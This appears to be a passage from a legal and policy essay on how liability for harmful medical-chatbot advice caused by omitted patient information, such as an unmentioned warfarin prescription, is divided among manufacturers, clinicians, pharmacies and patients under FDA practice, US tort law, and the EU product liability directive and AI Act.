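The Chamber's filing is the most detailed. It supports using the FDA's two-axis grid to guide risk management and evidence, but opposes using it as a new classification system. It also objects to testing a device's general "competency" and prefers tests of particular tasks under defined conditions, the first example being gathering relevant patient information. Although the Chamber was not writing about prompt faults, a test of whether a tool can gather relevant information must also test whether it detects missing information. On this point the Chamber and the doctors are closer than their filings suggest.

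The American Hospital Association (AHA) has sent the FDA recommendations on regulating medical devices that use generative AI (AHA News, 2026). In an earlier letter on measuring AI device performance, AHA (2025) asked the FDA to set risk-based standards for post-sale evaluation that apply to vendors and developers, and to address the infrastructure barriers to such evaluation. Hospitals would be the obvious partners in any shared duty, but the AHA's mention of infrastructure suggests they would probably object that some of them lack the resources, since a small rural hospital may have nobody who can audit a language model.

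The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI, but it was already concerned about liability. In its 2025 comments on a federal AI action plan, the AMA said liability was a leading worry for physicians and made them hesitate to use AI, and it supported limiting their liability for "AI errors and performance issues". The AMA had also opposed a federal anti-discrimination rule that, in its final form, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then a leader of the AMA, told TechNation that some proposals would make the end user solely liable for an algorithm's output.

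The AMA's argument is strong when a doctor enters the right facts and gets a wrong answer, but it is less clear what "AI errors" means when the doctor left out the patient's kidney disease. The AMA's other positions imply that doctors should do some checking. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that AMA delegates voted in June 2026 to seek standards that would give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate and trust" from decision support tools. A doctor who has such information but does not evaluate it has a weaker claim to protection.

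Device makers have mostly asked the FDA to keep its current rules. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new regulatory pathways. MedTech Dive found the same division in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices in use, where device companies opposed new requirements and medical groups argued that manufacturers should do the reporting.

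Existing rules are not a soft option on this question, because a critical omission already belongs in the risk file under them.

In an earlier consultation, patients asked for stronger reporting after devices are sold. At a meeting of the FDA's advisory committee on digital health, patient advocate Cordovano argued that patients should count as the end users of clinical AI devices and be able to give structured feedback. She cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know when AI was used in their care. "We have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care," she said, according to MedTech Dive.

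Her point limits how much responsibility anyone can fairly give to patients. If a hospital's software reads a patient's message and a language model drafts the reply, the patient may leave out her warfarin because she believes she is writing to the doctor who prescribed it, and she can't adjust what she writes for a tool she doesn't know about.

### How American law divides the loss

American product liability is mostly state law, and many courts draw on a summary by the American Law Institute, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under it, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. A warning does not excuse the manufacturer if a safer design was reasonable and the warning would leave a significant risk in place. This is close to the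 order of risk controls in device law, which puts safer design before warnings.

Foreseeable risks include those from uses that the manufacturer never wanted. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column into a driver's head. General Motors argued that crashing is not an intended use of a car. The federal appeals court held that crashes are foreseeable and that manufacturers must take reasonable care to design for them. A patient's failure to mention a medicine is easier to foresee than any particular crash, and the man with the sore knee was using the chatbot as its maker intended. His lawyers would have to identify a safer alternative design, and their best evidence would be a competing product that asks about blood thinners.

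#### Comparative fault

The manufacturer could still argue that the man was partly to blame. In most states, a jury divides the fault and the court reduces the damages by the claimant's share. If the jury put his loss at $400,000 and his share of the blame at 10%, he would receive $360,000. Many states award nothing to a claimant whose share reaches or passes half.

The patient's share of responsibility depends on whether he took reasonable care, which depends partly on the chatbot's design. If the chatbot never asked for the information he left out, he did what an ordinary person would do, and his share should be small or nil. If it asked in plain words and he lied, a jury could find him mostly at fault or find no defect at all. Asking therefore protects the patient and helps the company defend itself in court, which weakens the argument that a duty to ask would be an unfair burden.

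#### The learned intermediary

Manufacturers of prescription drugs and devices can normally meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is the "learned intermediary" between the company and the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history and so can decide which warnings apply.

The learned intermediary doctrine would help a manufacturer if a doctor used the tool and passed on its advice, but it fits poorly with a prescription app that talks to patients directly. Although UpDoc's patients need a prescription, no doctor takes part in the conversations about their readings. The Restatement recognises an exception when the manufacturer has reason to know that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk. New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to a company that had advertised a contraceptive directly to patients (*Perez v. Wyeth*, 1999). A patient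 could make a similar argument about an app that gives advice between appointments.

The doctrine concerns warnings, and in many states it is not a defense to a claim that the design itself was defective. The Restatement, however, makes such claims very hard to win against makers of prescription products.

Many courts have applied the same reasoning to pharmacists, holding that they need not repeat the doctor's warnings. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), however, a pharmacy had filled a prescription for a painkiller although its records showed that the customer was allergic to aspirin and related drugs, which made the painkiller dangerous for her. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with such specific knowledge has a duty to warn the customer or the doctor. A tool with the patient's medication list in its memory would be in a comparable position, and its manufacturer would have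 trouble explaining why it gave no warning.

#### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability applies to products, and American courts have often refused to treat the ideas in a book as one. A company can argue that its chatbot's answers are speech or information rather than a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a companion chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

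The case was not about medical advice, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Its distinction between ideas and app features would still help the man on warfarin. "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain" is a true idea, but the lack of a step that checks for blood thinners is a feature of the app.

FDA clearance would probably not block his claim either. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it let claims proceed over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which UpDoc also used.

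### How European law divides it

The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability law with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A substantially modified older product counts as new, so an existing chatbot whose language model is replaced in 2027 may fall under the new rules.

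Several provisions bear on prompt faults:

- A court that decides whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration by someone using machinery.
- The court must also consider the needs of the group for whom the manufacturer intended the product. For a symptom checker, that group includes sick and frightened people.
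- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.
- The court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but it may not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient because a third party, such as a doctor, contributed.

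Under the EU rule on third parties, if a pharmacist and a chatbot both overlook a patient's warfarin, the patient can claim the whole loss from the chatbot's manufacturer, which may then pursue the pharmacist under national law. In much of the United States, the manufacturer would pay only its own share.

The manufacturer's best defence is that its answer was information rather than a product. An Austrian newspaper once recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain but told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The recitals of the new directive likewise exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product".

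A chatbot, unlike a newspaper or a textbook, advises a particular person, but a court could still treat the sentence "take ibuprofen" as information and the software that produced it as a product. The judge in Florida drew the same distinction. The man's lawyers would therefore do better to challenge the check missing from the software than the sentence.

In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 takes account of what people might reasonably be expected to do with a product, and allows a court to reduce damages if the claimant was partly at fault. Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, so it is doubtful whether it covers software used over the internet. The Law Commission took on a review of the Act in 2025.

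#### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes organisations that use AI partly responsible. Under Article 26, a hospital or other "deployer" of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and report serious incidents. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. For medical devices, these duties apply from August 2028.

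A prompt is input data under the Act because the system produces its output from it. When a hospital's staff write the prompts or its records feed them, Article 26 therefore makes the hospital partly responsible for that data. The extent of this responsibility is less clear. Article 26 requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but "representative" describes a collection of data, and it is hard to say whether one patient's message is representative. Article 10 also requires the data that developers use to train and test a model to be as complete and free of errors as possible. Article 26 has no such requirement, so a hospital that sends the tool a relevant but incomplete medication list may have complied.

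Article 26 does not help the man at home, because he has no deployer. It requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, if they control them, but the new liability directive gives injured people three years to sue, so the logs may be gone before a claim is filed. COPIC told its doctors that an investigation of an AI claim would need the tool's exact version, configuration and activity logs. Without them, nobody can tell whether the pharmacist left out the warfarin or the model ignored it.

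### Testing ways to share the duty

A scheme for dividing the duty should work for a drug interaction that is severe, well known and easy to miss. In one version of this test, the man with the sore knee asks a chatbot at home. In the other, he asks at a pharmacy, where the pharmacist uses a tool that her chain has bought. She pastes in an accurate list of the medicines her shop has supplied to him, but it doesn't include his warfarin, which he gets from a hospital clinic. The tool finds no interaction and suggests ibuprofen.

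| Scheme | Man asks at home | Pharmacist pastes the list |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries the duty | Fails, because he does not know that warfarin matters | Works if she asks him, and fails on a busy day |
| The manufacturer answers for every foreseeable fault | Works, but few companies could afford it across all subjects | Works at the cost of many questions she would have asked anyway |
| The manufacturer answers only for faults that are both common and severe | Depends on how one counts "common" | Depends on how one counts "common" |
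| The manufacturer answers for severe faults, however rare | Works | Works if the tool shows what it has not checked |
| The manufacturer shares the duty with the employer | No employer to share it with | Works if each knows its part |

Covering only faults that are common and severe would keep costs down, but whether a fault counts as common depends on the denominator. In the invented figures, 5,000 people a year fail to mention that they take warfarin, out of a million questions about painkillers. That is 0.5%, so the fault would fall outside the duty if a regulator defined "common" as 1% of conversations. Among people who take warfarin, however, the rate is 50%. A company that could choose its own denominator could therefore exclude its worst faults from the duty.

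Severity is a better threshold, and it matches the FDA's approach to critical tasks. The company can then use frequency to prioritise its work on faults that cause only mild harm, such as a vague question about a rash. The list of severe faults stays manageable if it includes only those a competent pharmacist would recognise.

A severity rule can backfire for pharmacists if the manufacturer complies by showing a pop-up question every time. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A pharmacist who has dismissed fifty alerts in a morning will probably dismiss an important one too. A professional tool should interrupt only for the most dangerous gaps and show the others beside the answer.

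Sharing the duty with the employer suits the pharmacy well, since each party holds something the others lack:

- The manufacturer knows which facts its tool needs. It has to make the tool show that the list contains no blood thinner and that the list may be incomplete.
- The pharmacy chain controls the records. It has to connect the tool to the fullest medication record available, or tell staff plainly that the tool sees only the chain's own supplies.
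- The pharmacist has the customer in front of her. She has to ask him what else he takes.

If the manufacturer, clinician and patient each check for errors, one may still catch the warfarin when the other two miss it. The danger is that each relies on the others, as in Alberta, where a second nurse checked the first nurse's figure under the same conditions and agreed with it. Contracts make this worse when a vendor's terms make the customer responsible for all input. Such a clause may decide which company reimburses the other, but it does not add a question to the screen, and under the new EU directive it cannot limit the patient's claim against the manufacturer.

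Schemes for sharing responsibility also have to cover changes made by the deployer. Suppose the chain finds the blood thinner prompt irritating and turns it off. The chain has then taken on much of the risk, and in the EU a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties under the AI Act. But a manufacturer that let deployers disable a critical safeguard with a single setting should have expected somebody to do it. It could have kept the prompt on permanently and let the chain choose only how it appears.
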